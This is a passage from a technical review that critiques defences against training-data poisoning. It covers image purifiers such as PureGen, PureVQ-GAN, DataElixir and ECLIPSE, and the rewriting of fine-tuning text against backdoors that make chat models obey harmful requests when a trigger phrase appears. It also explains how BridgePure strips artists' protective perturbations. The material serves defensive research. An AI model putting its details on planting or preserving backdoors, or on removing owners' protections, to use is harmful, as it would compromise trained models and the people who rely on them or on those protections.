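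Bhat and colleagues give the example of a horse image perturbed so that a classifier labels it "dog". The perturbation is too small to move the image out of the low-energy region that contains horses, so the steps replace the dog-like features with ones more typical of horses. The resulting horse differs slightly from the one in the original photograph.

If the run went on too long, the purifier could turn the image into another animal while keeping the label "horse", creating a mislabelled example. The energy model does not use labels, so nothing in the procedure checks for this.

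The description leaves two details unclear for anyone reproducing the method. According to the text, the images the model generates during training start from realistic images, but the pseudocode starts them from random noise. The starting point matters because energy-based models can easily learn to produce good images in short runs and unrealistic ones in long runs. The pseudocode also gives a step size of 0.01, which is more likely to be the size of the noise, √(2Δτ), than Δτ itself. If it were Δτ, the noise from a single update would move a CIFAR-10 image by a distance of about √0.02 × √3,072 ≈ 7.8, more than the plotted distances reach after 2,000 updates.

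### Adding limited noise and removing it

The diffusion version first adds noise to the image and then has a trained network remove it. Adding t steps of noise at once gives

xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

where aₜ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at step 1,000. PureGen normally stops at step 75 and then runs the learned denoising process back to zero. The next table assumes the usual schedule for aₜ and pixel values scaled from −1 to 1.

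| Noise steps | Weight of the image | Weight of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| 125 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| 250 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

At step 75, the noise on each pixel value is typically about 32 steps on the 0–255 scale, four times the 8-step limit of a common clean-label attack. This suggests that the noise masks the perturbation. Nie and colleagues support this by proving that adding more noise never increases the difference between the distributions of clean and attacked images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

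But the proof does not show how close the distributions are at any given step, and at step 75 they may still be far apart. A perturbation of 8 intensity steps at every pixel moves an image a Euclidean distance of 1.74, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The noise has a standard deviation of only about 0.13 in that direction. Someone who knew the clean image and the exact perturbation could therefore almost always tell whether the noisy image contained it.

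The denoising network removes the perturbation, which the noise alone does not destroy. The network has learned what ordinary images look like, so it treats a faint, unfamiliar pattern as more noise. If the pattern resembled ordinary detail, the network might restore it.

Nie and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the purified image x̂ can end up from the clean image x. With high probability,

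‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂

where δ is the perturbation, γ grows with the amount of noise added, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The last two terms rise with γ, which explains why too much noise damages the image. The first term never shrinks, so the formula on its own would recommend adding no noise at all. The case for adding some comes from the other proof and from experiments.

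### Training on the first 250 noise steps

A purifier never starts from pure noise, so it does not need all 1,000 steps of a standard diffusion model. Bhat and colleagues therefore train their model only on the first 250 steps, so that all its capacity goes into restoring images that are still partly visible. The resulting model produced unrealistic images when they used it to generate new ones.

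They compared models trained on different numbers of steps against a strong version of the Narcissus attack, which changes each pixel value by up to 16 out of 255 in 1% of the training images.

| Noise steps added and removed | Clean accuracy, 250-step model | Clean accuracy, 1,000-step model | Poison success, 250-step model | Poison success, 1,000-step model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 91.0% | 90.1% | 7.1% | 9.1% |
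| 100 | 90.6% | 89.0% | 5.6% | 7.0% |
| 125 | 89.8% | 88.0% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| 150 | 89.6% | 86.8% | 4.2% | 5.1% |

The gain in clean accuracy is clear, since it is at least several times larger than the variation between runs. It is unclear whether protection improved, because poison success varied by about three to seven percentage points between the ten target classes, which is more than the difference between the models. The final paper calls the improvement slight in its main text, although the word "significantly" remains in the caption to these results. A model trained on only 150 steps did worse than the 250-step one on both measures.

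Bhat and colleagues also report that ready-made diffusion models trained on all 1,000 steps protect about as well. A defender who has no separate images to train a purifier on can therefore use a ready-made model, provided they trust whoever trained it.

### What the distance curves show

The table illustrates the basic trade-off. Each additional noise step lowers both the poison success rate and the clean accuracy. To choose a stopping point for ordinary attacks, Bhat and colleagues took clean images, added known perturbations and plotted three distances as purification went on:

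- from the clean image to its own purified version;
- from the clean image to the purified version of the poisoned image;
- from the poisoned image to the purified version of the poisoned image.

Purification starts from the poisoned image, so the purified image's distance from the poisoned image is initially zero, and its distance from the clean original equals the size of the perturbation. The distance from the poisoned image then grows faster, and after about 150 energy steps or 75 diffusion steps, the purified image is closer to the clean original than to the poisoned version. Bhat and colleagues use these step counts when a classifier trains from scratch on data with perturbations of up to 8/255. They say that this "fully purifies the majority of the dataset".

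The crossing point is weaker evidence than that. Let z be the purified image. Expanding the squared distances gives

‖x + δ − z‖² − ‖x − z‖² = ‖δ‖² − 2(z − x)·δ

The right-hand side is positive exactly when (z − x)·δ is less than half of ‖δ‖². This means the purified image is closer to the clean image than to the poisoned one when less than half of the perturbation remains, measured along the direction of δ. Changes perpendicular to δ cancel out. Suppose δ has length 1.74 and purification also moves the image by 2 perpendicular to δ. If half of the perturbation remains, z is 2.18 from both the clean and the poisoned image. If 30% remains, z is 2.07 from the clean image and 2.34 from the poisoned one.

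The plotted curves cover many images, so they show roughly when purification has removed half of a typical perturbation. Since PureGen cut the success rate of Narcissus from 44% to under 2% at these step counts, the attack seems to fail well before its perturbation is gone. This may be because what remains differs from image to image, so the classifier has no consistent pattern to learn. Training a classifier on clean images with half-strength triggers added would test this. If the attack still worked, the purifier must do more than weaken the trigger.

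A defender cannot draw these curves for a suspect dataset, because they require the clean originals. The defender must instead add perturbations of an assumed size to clean images, much as Geiping and colleagues simulate attacks during training. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that the best number of steps depends on the size of the perturbation. Their method therefore needs no description of the attack while it runs, but choosing the number of steps involves guessing how strong the attack is.

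They use more steps when the defender starts from a pretrained network:

| What the defender trains | Energy steps | Diffusion steps |
|---|---|---|
| The whole network from scratch | 150 | 75 |
| Only the last layer of a pretrained network | 500 | 125 |
| All of a pretrained network | 1,000 | 125 |

The defender knows which of these applies, so they can choose the row without knowing anything about the attacker. But the crossing point justifies only the first row. Most of the attacks on pretrained networks also poisoned 10% of the data instead of 1%, and the paper does not separate the effect of the higher poisoning rate from that of pretraining. According to *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (2021), energy-based purification of test images typically took more than 1,000 steps. PureGen's 150 steps are far fewer, but most of that reduction is lost in the last row.

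When they run for longer, the energy-based version stays close to the original image, but the diffusion version moves steadily further away. Each extra step of noise hides more of the image, and the diffusion network has to fill in what it can no longer recover.

PureGen trains the classifier on one purified copy of each image. In principle, it should train on an average over many random purifications, but this would take too long. Bhat and colleagues argue that a single copy is enough because different runs on the same image give similar results.

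### Purifying only high-energy images

The energy model can also score images without changing them. Poisoned images tend to have higher energy than clean ones, and Bhat and colleagues describe the two groups in their slides as "quite separable". The defender can therefore compromise between filtering and purifying by purifying only the fraction k of training images with the highest energy. Ordinary PureGen is the case k = 1.

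This again requires deciding which images to treat as poisoned, which purification was meant to avoid. Mistaking a clean image with unusually high energy for a poisoned one now does less harm, because the image loses some detail instead of being removed from the dataset. However, a poisoned image with low energy still enters training with its poison intact.

The published setting is k = 0.5, so on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, the defender would purify 25,000 images and leave 25,000 untouched. If the energies separated poisoned images from clean ones well, purifying a few percent of the images should have been enough. The choice of half suggests that the energies overlap considerably, at least for some target classes, or that Bhat and colleagues preferred a wide margin. Against the strong version of Narcissus, this option kept clean accuracy about four points higher than purifying everything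 with the diffusion version, and gave similar protection.

Bhat and colleagues also combined the two versions, either by running one after the other or by alternating short runs of each. For the alternating method, their preprint lists five rounds of 10 energy steps and 50 diffusion steps, but their slides list seven rounds of 25 and 50 for the same results. It is unclear which setting produced them.

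Bhat and colleagues had little intuition to guide their choice of k and the number of rounds, so they searched extensively, training classifiers on data poisoned with Narcissus and measuring how often the attack succeeded. These extensions are therefore less attack-agnostic than basic PureGen, and a setting that suits Narcissus may not suit another attack. Bhat and colleagues leave the extensions out of their main results because of the amount of tuning involved.

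### A codebook with 512 entries

PureVQ-GAN, a 2025 method from largely the same team, replaces the many small steps with a single pass through a network. It forces each image through a short code and rebuilds the image from the code alone. The pass has three stages:

1. An encoder turns the 32 × 32 image into an 8 × 8 grid. Each of the 64 positions holds a vector of 256 numbers.
2. At each position, the method replaces the vector with the nearest one from a codebook, a fixed list of 512 vectors learned during training.
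3. A decoder builds a new image from the 64 chosen vectors.

If z is the encoder's vector at some position and e₁ to e₅₁₂ are the codebook entries, the method replaces z with the eₖ that minimises ‖z − eₖ‖. Before this replacement, the grid holds 64 × 256 = 16,384 numbers, more than five times as many as the image. Any forced loss of information therefore comes entirely from the codebook, not from the grid's smaller size.

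Training combines three losses. The first penalises the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction. The second pulls the encoder's vectors and the codebook entries towards each other. The third comes from a discriminator that learns to distinguish reconstructions from real images, which pushes the decoder to produce sharp reconstructions. A version trained without the discriminator still defended well, but its blurry images lowered the classifier's accuracy.

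Rounding to the nearest codebook entry removes some small changes and enlarges others. For example, a codebook might have only two entries, 1 and 2, and a perturbation might add 0.2 to the encoder's output. An image with output 1.1 moves to 1.3 and still gets entry 1, so its reconstruction does not change. An image with output 1.4 moves to 1.6 and gets entry 2 instead of entry 1, so the change of 0.2 becomes a change of 1. A trigger that has no effect on some images and a different effect on others is hard for a classifier to learn.

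### The size of the bottleneck

Choosing one of 512 entries takes 9 bits, because 2⁹ = 512. The code for a whole image takes 64 × 9 = 576 bits, or 72 bytes. The raw image has 32 × 32 pixels with three 8-bit colour values each, or 24,576 bits in total, so the code is about 43 times smaller.

*PUREVQ-GAN* argues that such a code has room for the content of a natural image but not for the poison as well, but the bit count does not support this. A backdoor trigger is the same pattern in every poisoned image, so the code only has to record whether the trigger is present, which takes one bit out of 576. If the trigger reliably changed a few of the 64 entries, the decoder could reproduce it or turn it into another consistent pattern. Whether this happens depends on what the encoder and codebook have learned to represent, and on whether the attacker designed the trigger with them in mind.

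Experiments with other codebook sizes also suggest that the protection comes from the rounding itself, and that the exact number of bits matters little within the range tested. The poison success rate was close to zero with 64 entries (a 384-bit code), as it was with 512 entries. With 2,048 entries the code could hold 704 bits, but the model used only about 500 to 600 of the entries. Smaller codes mainly made the images less detailed and lowered clean accuracy.

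The description of the encoder is also inconsistent. It lists four blocks that each halve the width and height, which would reduce a 32 × 32 image to 2 × 2 and leave a code of only 36 bits. But the paper twice gives the grid as 8 × 8, so probably only two of the blocks halve the width and height.

### Reconstruction quality above 40 dB

The paper reports that purified images have an average peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) above 40 decibels, and calls this nearly lossless. PSNR measures how close two images are. On the 0–255 scale,

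PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / e)

where e is the root-mean-square difference between the pixel values. A PSNR of 40 dB means a typical difference of 2.55 steps. A change of 8 steps at every pixel gives 20 · log₁₀(255 / 8) ≈ 30 dB.

This looks like a contradiction. To remove a perturbation of 8 steps completely, a purifier has to change the poisoned image by at least 8 steps, so the result can be no closer to that image than 30 dB. *PUREVQ-GAN* does not state which two images it compares, and the meaning of the figure depends on this:

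| Images compared | What 40 dB implies for an 8-step perturbation |
|---|---|
| Poisoned image and its purified version | At least 68% of the perturbation remains |
| Clean original and the purified version of the poisoned image | At most 32% of the perturbation remains |
| Clean image and its own purified version | Nothing about the perturbation |

The percentages come from dividing 2.55 by 8 and again measure what remains along the perturbation's direction. Real perturbations stay below the limit at some pixels, so they are slightly easier to remove within 40 dB.

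The last row is the most likely explanation, and it would resolve the contradiction. Only 1% of the training images were poisoned, so an average over the whole training set mostly reflects clean images. If a clean image and its poisoned copy received the same code, the output could match the clean image at 40 dB but the poisoned one at only about 30 dB. This would be ideal purification, but an average over mostly clean images cannot show that it happened.

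It is also surprising that 576 bits are enough for 40 dB on clean images, since that is little more than half a bit per pixel and the decoder would have to recover every colour value to within about 2.55 steps. The network may have managed this by memorising its training images. The main results come from a model with 300 million parameters, trained on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images that it purifies. Those images contain about 154 million colour values, so the model has roughly two parameters for each. If it has memorised the images, 16 bits are enough to identify which one to reproduce.

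If memorisation explains the figure, the PSNR should be much lower on images that the model did not train on, but the paper does not report PSNR separately for the test set. Its deployment instructions include purifying test images, which PureGen does not do. If the experiments followed those instructions, the classifiers' clean accuracy of 91–95% is good evidence that the model can reconstruct unseen images. However, the description of the experiments mentions purifying only the training data.

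The same omission affects the backdoor results. If the purifier also cleaned the test images, it may have removed the trigger before the classifier received it, so a low attack success rate would not show that the classifier had failed to learn the backdoor. The paper also describes training its purifier on poisoned data as matching PureGen's procedure, but PureGen's main results came from purifiers trained on separate images.

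Reporting PSNR for the poisoned images alone, comparing each purified image with both its clean original and its poisoned version, would show how much of the perturbation survives. Measuring poison success with and without purifying the test images would show whether the protection comes from training on purified data or from removing the trigger at test time.

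## Which poisons purification can and cannot remove

PureGen and PureVQ-GAN change the images in a training set but keep the labels. An attacker can therefore defeat both by labelling an untouched photograph of a frog as "dog". Purification hardly alters the photograph because it already looks like an ordinary image, so the classifier still trains on a frog with the wrong label.

### Wrong labels and visible triggers

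Backdoors with changed labels raise the same problem. Suppose an attacker takes 5,000 CIFAR-10 images from the nine classes other than "aeroplane", pastes a patch on each and labels them all "aeroplane". Even if a purifier removes every patch, the training set will contain 5,000 real aeroplanes and 5,000 other pictures labelled "aeroplane", which is the same result as label flipping.

A visible patch is also harder to remove than a faint perturbation. The white square in BadNets covers 3 × 3 pixels and can change each colour value by almost the full range of 255 steps. PureGen usually adds noise of about 32 steps, which leaves a white square on a dark background clearly visible, and the denoising network may well restore it.

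In *DATAELIXIR* (2024), Zhou, Lv and colleagues address both problems by purifying images repeatedly and correcting labels. The defender needs a diffusion model trained on similar images, but no trusted examples from the suspect dataset. The method works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the suspect data, so that it learns any backdoor they contain.
2. Add 150 steps of noise to each training image and remove it with the diffusion model, five times in a row. Keep the last ten images from each round, which makes 50 per training image, and classify them all.
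3. Sort the training images by these 50 predictions. If nearly all match the given label, the image counts as clean. If nearly all agree on a different label, it counts as poisoned. If the second most common prediction occurs at least five times, it counts as suspicious.
4. Find the attacker's target class. For each class, count the poisoned and suspicious images that carry its label, and measure how varied their predictions are. If one class stands out, treat it as the target.
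5. Replace the poisoned and suspicious images in the target class with purified versions and correct their labels. Poisoned images get the label that the predictions agreed on. For suspicious images, a new classifier trained on the repaired data helps choose the label.

The classifier from step 1 has learned the backdoor, so it labels a patched bird "aeroplane" but changes the label to "bird" once the patch is gone. The method uses this change to detect the poison.

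Zhou and colleagues tested nine attacks in total, eight of them on CIFAR-10 and seven on Tiny ImageNet. The poison success rate averaged 1.5% on CIFAR-10, with a clean accuracy of 93.4%, and 0.8% on Tiny ImageNet, with a clean accuracy of 65.7%. The most successful attack on both datasets used a smooth, low-frequency trigger, but it succeeded only 4.6% of the time on CIFAR-10. Correcting the labels was essential, since replacing Zhou and colleagues' rule for choosing labels with a baseline rule raised the success rate by 63 percentage points.

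The false alarms are more serious than their low overall rate suggests. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the defence changed the labels of 0.89% of clean images, or about 400. It corrects labels only in the target class, so all 400 must be among that class's 5,000 or so genuine images. Roughly 8% of those images therefore got a new label, most likely a wrong one.

Zhou and colleagues report detecting 92.8% of the poisons in LC, a clean-label backdoor, but this result is puzzling. They count a poison as detected when its label changes, and these labels were correct to begin with, so by that definition the defence gave most of the poisons wrong labels. The false alarm rate of 3.8% would also mean that it relabelled about two-fifths of the clean images in the target class. Yet clean accuracy was 93.4%, which is surprisingly high if one class was damaged that much. Zhou and colleagues may have counted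 detections differently for this attack.

DataElixir also depends on finding a target class. It might correct flipped labels if they had all been changed to the same class, although Zhou and colleagues did not test this. If an attacker flipped labels at random, every class would contain a similar number of suspicious images, so DataElixir would not find a target class and would leave the labels unchanged.

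Some backdoors have the same property. In an all-to-all attack, the attacker moves each triggered image to the next class, so every class is a target. In an untargeted attack, triggered images get random wrong labels. Hou and colleagues tested five detectors on 14 attacks of these two kinds on CIFAR-10, and none caught more than 35% of the poison in any attack. Several of the same detectors caught nearly all the poison in attacks with a single target class. FLARE, their own filter, caught 81–100% in the all-to-all and untargeted attacks by examining every layer of the network. They did not test DataElixir. It worked with two or three target classes out of ten, but its search for one unusual class would probably fail against these attacks.

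A diffusion model can remove triggers even if it was trained on a different kind of image, but it may not remove a trigger that was in its training data. With a model trained on faces, DataElixir kept the success rate of five attacks on CIFAR-10 below 1.4%, though clean accuracy dropped to about 90%. A model trained on images with the BadNets trigger still removed four other triggers, but BadNets itself succeeded 99.8% of the time because the model had learned to restore the patch as a normal part of an image.

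### Perturbations across a whole training set

The attacks above leave most of the training images clean, but indiscriminate poisoning can alter all of them. The simplest version, called URP, adds one fixed pattern of random noise to every frog image, another to every ship image, and so on. The classifier learns the patterns instead of the animals and objects, so its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, which have no pattern, falls from 95% to 17%. The labels are correct, so a purifier only has to clean the images.

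*ECLIPSE* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents a purifier for this situation. The defender has a trusted set of 2,000 images, equal to 4% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The method makes four extra copies of each image and trains a diffusion model on the resulting 10,000. It then adds 100 steps of noise to every suspect image and uses the model to remove that noise. Finally, it turns each image grey with a probability of 40% and adds a little random noise, which stays in the image.

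As described, the copying should have no effect. The procedure trains for a fixed 250,000 steps and picks a random image at each step. Every image has the same number of copies, so each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of selection with or without copying. Wang and colleagues measured an average gain of 1.1 points from copying, but they do not report repeated runs. Their other results suggest that single runs may vary considerably. For example, increasing the trusted set from 4% to 8% lowered accuracy against one poison from 83% to 66%, although more clean data should have helped.

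The last two steps are there because some perturbations survive the diffusion model, mostly smooth, low-frequency patterns such as a faint tint across part of the image. A plausible reason is the one that applies to PureGen's energy-based version, which is slow to remove changes in directions where ordinary images vary a lot, such as low-frequency patterns. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the survival of these patterns to the added noise being high-frequency, but noise drawn independently for each pixel is equally strong at all frequencies.

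A simple denoiser shows how this works with added noise. Suppose one component of an image, such as the overall brightness of a region, has variance S across ordinary images, and the added noise has variance N. The best linear estimate of the original keeps this share of the component's deviation from its average:

share kept = S / (S + N)

If a smooth component has S = 50N, the denoiser keeps 98% of it, including any poison there. If fine static has S = 0.1N, the denoiser keeps only 9%. With ten times the noise variance, it still keeps 83% of the smooth component but only 1% of the fine one. Adding noise therefore destroys the picture's fine detail long before it removes a smooth poison. A diffusion model is not linear, but it also tends to keep patterns that are common in its training images.

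The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after each combination of steps. Wang and colleagues class the first four poisons as low-frequency and the rest as high-frequency.

| Poison | No defence | Diffusion only | Diffusion and greyscale | Diffusion and light noise | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 17.6% | 27.5% | 73.2% | 61.3% | 82.8% |
| REM | 27.3% | 35.7% | 67.5% | 77.3% | 82.7% |
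| LSP | 24.5% | 39.9% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 84.6% |
| EFP | 86.6% | 75.9% | 77.6% | 76.7% | 77.2% |
| SEP | 9.0% | 45.0% | 41.3% | 84.1% | 82.9% |
| TAP | 26.2% | 86.6% | 86.3% | 86.9% | 86.1% |
| URP | 16.8% | 86.9% | 85.6% | 87.5% | 87.0% |
| AR | 10.6% | 84.0% | 84.2% | 87.6% | 87.3% |

The diffusion model alone was enough against TAP, URP and AR, but it recovered little accuracy for EM, REM and LSP. Greyscale helped with those three because their perturbations act mainly through colour. With 40% of the images grey, a tint no longer reliably indicates the class, so the classifier is more likely to learn shapes.

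SEP is high-frequency, but what remains of it after diffusion closely resembles the picture's features. Adding light noise after diffusion disrupted this residue and raised accuracy from 45% to 84%. Light noise alone reached only 12%.

EFP is meant to defeat adversarial training and does little harm to an ordinary classifier. Purifying the data with ECLIPSE did more damage than the poison, lowering the classifier's accuracy from 86.6% to 77.2%. A defender who can't tell which poison is present has to accept this risk.

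The diffusion model helps mainly against two of the eight poisons, SEP and AR. Greyscale and light noise alone gave an average accuracy of 70.5%, compared with 83.8% for all three steps, but for the other six poisons diffusion added only about two points on average. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, reached 79% across the eight poisons without any trusted data. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues tested three poisons with two networks, and JPEG compression beat ECLIPSE in four of the six comparisons. All three were high-frequency poisons, so the ImageNet results do not show whether ECLIPSE's greyscale step still works on larger photographs.

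Calling the method universal is also questionable, because the greyscale and light-noise steps target weaknesses of particular known poisons, and the method was tested on those same poisons. A new smooth poison that did not depend on colour might survive all three steps. Wang and colleagues note that ECLIPSE is less effective against poisons that blur or filter the whole image without a limit on the size of the change. They say this is because diffusion purifiers can only remove bounded perturbations. DataElixir's success with visible patches shows that this claim is too strong, at least when a classifier helps to check the result.

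### Learning the removal from pairs

Artists and other owners add much of this poison to protect their work. Researchers call the resulting images unlearnable examples, and public tools such as Glaze and Mist offer similar protection for art. Purification doesn't distinguish protective perturbations from malicious ones, so a method that cleans a poisoned dataset can also strip the protection from someone's pictures.

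*BridgePure* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily a protective perturbation can be removed when the tool that adds it is public. Someone who wants to remove it collects a few unprotected pictures of the same kind, such as photographs that other guests took at a party, and uploads them to the tool to get protected versions. They can then train a model on these pairs to turn protected images back into unprotected ones.

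The model is a diffusion bridge, which starts from a given image instead of pure noise and here learns a path from the protected image to the original. It uses the protected image as a guide at every step, which helps it preserve details that ordinary purifiers blur.

With 500 pairs from CIFAR-10, BridgePure restored accuracy to at least 93.3% for seven of nine types of protection, compared with 94.0% on unprotected data. The exceptions were REM (84.3%) and TAP (86.8%). With 4,000 pairs, accuracy was at least 92.9% for all nine. These CIFAR-10 figures are slightly favourable because they are the best of four settings for each protection. On a dataset of 100 people's faces, one type of protection lowered accuracy from 87.8% to 1.7%, and BridgePure restored it to 87.8% with 500 pairs.

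To test purification on art, Wang and colleagues used Glaze or Mist to protect 20 paintings by one artist, who had consented. Five or ten of his other paintings were enough to train the bridge. After purification, an image generator fine-tuned on the 20 paintings no longer produced the irregular patterns that the protection had caused. The main evidence is a set of sample pictures, which are harder to assess than the accuracy figures.

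BridgePure can remove EM and LSP, which resisted ECLIPSE's diffusion step, because it learns what the perturbation looks like. It needs examples of the specific poison to do this, so it is not attack-agnostic. Protection tools are vulnerable because they have to be available to image owners, and anyone with access can use them to produce these examples. A malicious attacker has no reason to offer such a tool publicly. Wang and colleagues suggest that protection services could verify who owns the images before protecting them.

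The tests in *BridgePure* also complicate the explanation of why smooth poisons survive. AVATAR, an earlier purifier that uses only a diffusion model, restored accuracy there to 88–90% for EM, REM and LSP. In *ECLIPSE*, it reached only 27–40% on the same three. Its results in *ECLIPSE* are identical to those of ECLIPSE's own diffusion step on all eight poisons, so it probably used a diffusion model trained on the small trusted set. In *BridgePure*, its model was trained on all 50,000 unprotected images, including the originals of the ones it was purifying. A well-trained diffusion model can evidently remove smooth perturbations, but this one may have done so by memorising the originals, which a defender who needs a purifier would not have.

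AVATAR and the other existing purifiers in the comparison also produced images less similar to the originals than the protected images were, yet AVATAR restored accuracy to 88–91%. So purification can work without bringing an image closer to its original, as long as it breaks the link between the perturbation and the class. The distances that Bhat and colleagues use to set PureGen's stopping point therefore seem a poor guide to whether a poison still works.

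### Rewriting training text

The equivalent of a purifier for text is a language model that rewrites every training example before another model trains on it. Rewriting changes the wording but is supposed to keep the meaning, so it should be better at removing trigger phrases than harmful or false content.

Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, tested this on four chat models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on data with five kinds of backdoor, which make a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase is present. In a separate experiment, 2% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful but had no trigger, which weakened the models' refusals in general. They compared several ways of rewriting the data, including:

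- plain paraphrasing;
- rewriting with an instruction to make the text safe;
- the same instruction plus several similar, harmless examples from a trusted collection, a method they call open-book benign rewriting.

The table gives averages over the four models. Before any poisoning, the models complied with about 13% of the harmful requests in the second experiment.

| Rewriting method | Success rate of backdoors | Compliance after trigger-free poisoning |
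|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 69.1% |
| Plain paraphrase | 41.0% | 61.9% |
| Safety instruction | 40.2% | 59.8% |
| Safety instruction and harmless examples | 30.7% | 31.1% |

Paraphrasing nearly halved the success of the backdoors but did little about harmful examples without a trigger, and for two of the four models it did not help at all. We would expect this if paraphrasing disrupts wording but preserves content. Even the best method left the backdoors working almost a third of the time, possibly because some triggers carry meaning. Halloran and Bhatt mention published backdoors triggered by a company's name or the current year, which a faithful paraphrase has to keep.

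Open-book rewriting did much better on trigger-free poison because it isn't designed to preserve the meaning of harmful text. Harmless examples steer the rewriter towards acceptable content, so the method is closer to DataElixir's relabelling than to ordinary purification. It also depends on a trusted set of examples, since poisoned ones could steer the rewriter towards harmful content.

The evidence on text is thin. Halloran and Bhatt used a single rewriting model and fairly small chat models, and took their backdoors from one benchmark. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that paraphrasing a poisoned dataset usually weakened the poison's effect but did not remove it.

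Halloran and Bhatt also did not test false facts, which are probably the hardest case. If a training example gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened instead of 1923, a good paraphrase will keep the error. The sentence contains no odd phrase to remove and nothing that a safety instruction would flag. The rewriter would need the correct date to fix it, much as an image defence has to recognise a frog before it can correct the label "dog".

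## What the defences cost in accuracy and computing time

Filters discard some clean examples, and purifiers remove some detail from all of them. Both effects lower clean accuracy, so they can be compared on that measure. The defences also take computing time, both to train the generative model and to apply it to the dataset.

Discarding training data can lower accuracy. Bhat and colleagues tested the filter EPIC on CIFAR-10 at three settings. Clean accuracy was 94.8% with no defence, 91.3% at the mildest setting and 85.1% at the strictest. The stricter setting gave better protection, with the success rate of the gradient matching attack falling from 34% at the mildest setting to 10% at the strictest.

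### Accuracy when no poison is present

Defenders usually don't know whether a dataset contains poison, so they will often apply a defence to clean data. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should also measure accuracy after applying the defence to clean data and training on the result. Tests on poisoned data alone can hide a loss of accuracy. For example, if indiscriminate poison lowers accuracy to 20%, a defence might restore it to 85% but also lower accuracy on a clean dataset from 95% to 85%.

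The table shows their results on unpoisoned data. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over five networks.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 72.1% | 77.8% |
| ECLIPSE | 89.4% | 67.0% | 72.7% |
| Adversarial training | 88.7% | 66.8% | 71.9% |
| JPEG compression | 85.0% | 66.2% | 68.6% |
| AVATAR (diffusion only) | not reported | 72.3% | 73.1% |
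| Greyscale | not reported | 56.9% | 62.7% |

ECLIPSE lowered accuracy by about five points on both datasets. In their introduction, Wang and colleagues claim that it beats the best earlier defences by 4.41 points on this measure for CIFAR-10, but that is its lead over JPEG compression, and its lead over adversarial training was only 0.7 points. AVATAR did not lower accuracy on one ImageNet network and lowered it by 4.7 points on the other, so the greyscale and light noise that ECLIPSE adds after diffusion may account for much of its loss on ResNet-18.

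Whether a defence is worth a five-point loss in accuracy depends on how likely the data is to be poisoned. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ECLIPSE lost 4.5 points on clean data and gained an average of 56.5 points across the eight poisons from earlier work. On these figures, ECLIPSE raises expected accuracy if the chance of such poisoning is above about 7%.

A defender may be able to avoid the lost accuracy and extra computing time, because indiscriminate poison is easy to notice after training. Seven of the eight poisons lowered ResNet-18's accuracy below 30%. ECLIPSE already requires 2,000 trusted images, which, once labelled, are enough to measure a model's accuracy to within about a percentage point. The defender could first train without a defence and purify the data only if accuracy is poor. This doesn't work for backdoors and targeted poison, which barely change average accuracy.

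For those attacks, however, tests on poisoned data give a good estimate of how much a defence lowers accuracy on clean data. When only 1% of the images are poisoned, the other 99% largely determine clean accuracy. Undefended ResNet-18 models reached 94.8% in the gradient-matching tests by Bhat and colleagues, almost the same as the 95.0% that Wang and colleagues measured without poison.

### The CIFAR-10 benchmark

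*PUREVQ-GAN* compares seven conditions on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The friendly noise defence adds specially computed noise to each training image, typically up to 16 steps out of 255, to counteract smaller perturbations. Each pair of columns gives the poison success rate, then the clean accuracy.

| Defence | Gradient matching: success | Accuracy | Narcissus: success | Accuracy | Bullseye polytope: success | Accuracy |
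|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 94.84% | 43.95% | 94.89% | 46% | 89.84% |
| EPIC | 10% | 85.14% | 27.31% | 82.20% | 42% | 81.95% |
| Friendly noise | 0% | 91.15% | 8.32% | 91.01% | 8% | 87.82% |
| JPEG compression | 0% | 90.00% | 1.78% | 92.94% | 0% | 90.40% |
| PureGen, diffusion | 0% | 90.93% | 1.64% | 90.99% | 0% | 91.53% |
| PureGen, energy-based | 1% | 92.98% | 1.39% | 92.92% | 0% | 87.52% |
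| PureVQ-GAN | 0% | 92.80% | 1.64% | 94.61% | 0% | 91.43% |

The first six rows are identical to those in the main results table of *PureGen*, so only the last row is new. For bullseye polytope, that table gives a poisoning rate of 10%, while *PUREVQ-GAN* gives 1% for every attack. An appendix to *PureGen* also mentions 1% for this type of training, so the 10% figure may be a mistake.

Under the gradient matching attack, the energy-based version of PureGen raised the error rate on ordinary images from 5.2% to 7.0%. That is a loss of only about two points in accuracy, but about a third more mistakes. JPEG compression nearly doubled the error rate, to 10%.

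The last four rows are too close to rank by poison success. *PureGen* tested each defence against gradient matching in 100 trials, and an attack that never succeeds in 100 trials could still have a true success rate of up to about 3%. For Narcissus, part of the remaining success is ordinary misclassification. A model with 92.9% accuracy misclassifies 7.1% of images even without a trigger. If those errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 0.8% of images from other classes will be assigned to the attacker's class.

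PureVQ-GAN's accuracy of 94.61% under Narcissus would mean that purification barely reduces accuracy, but this figure is hard to reconcile with the 92.80% under gradient matching. Both training sets are 99% clean CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy differs between the two attacks by less than 0.1 points for undefended models and both versions of PureGen, but by 1.8 points for PureVQ-GAN. The paper also reports that accuracy reached about 92% with 50 million parameters and improved only marginally in larger models, which is more consistent with the lower figure. It would be worth testing the higher figure independently before relying on it.

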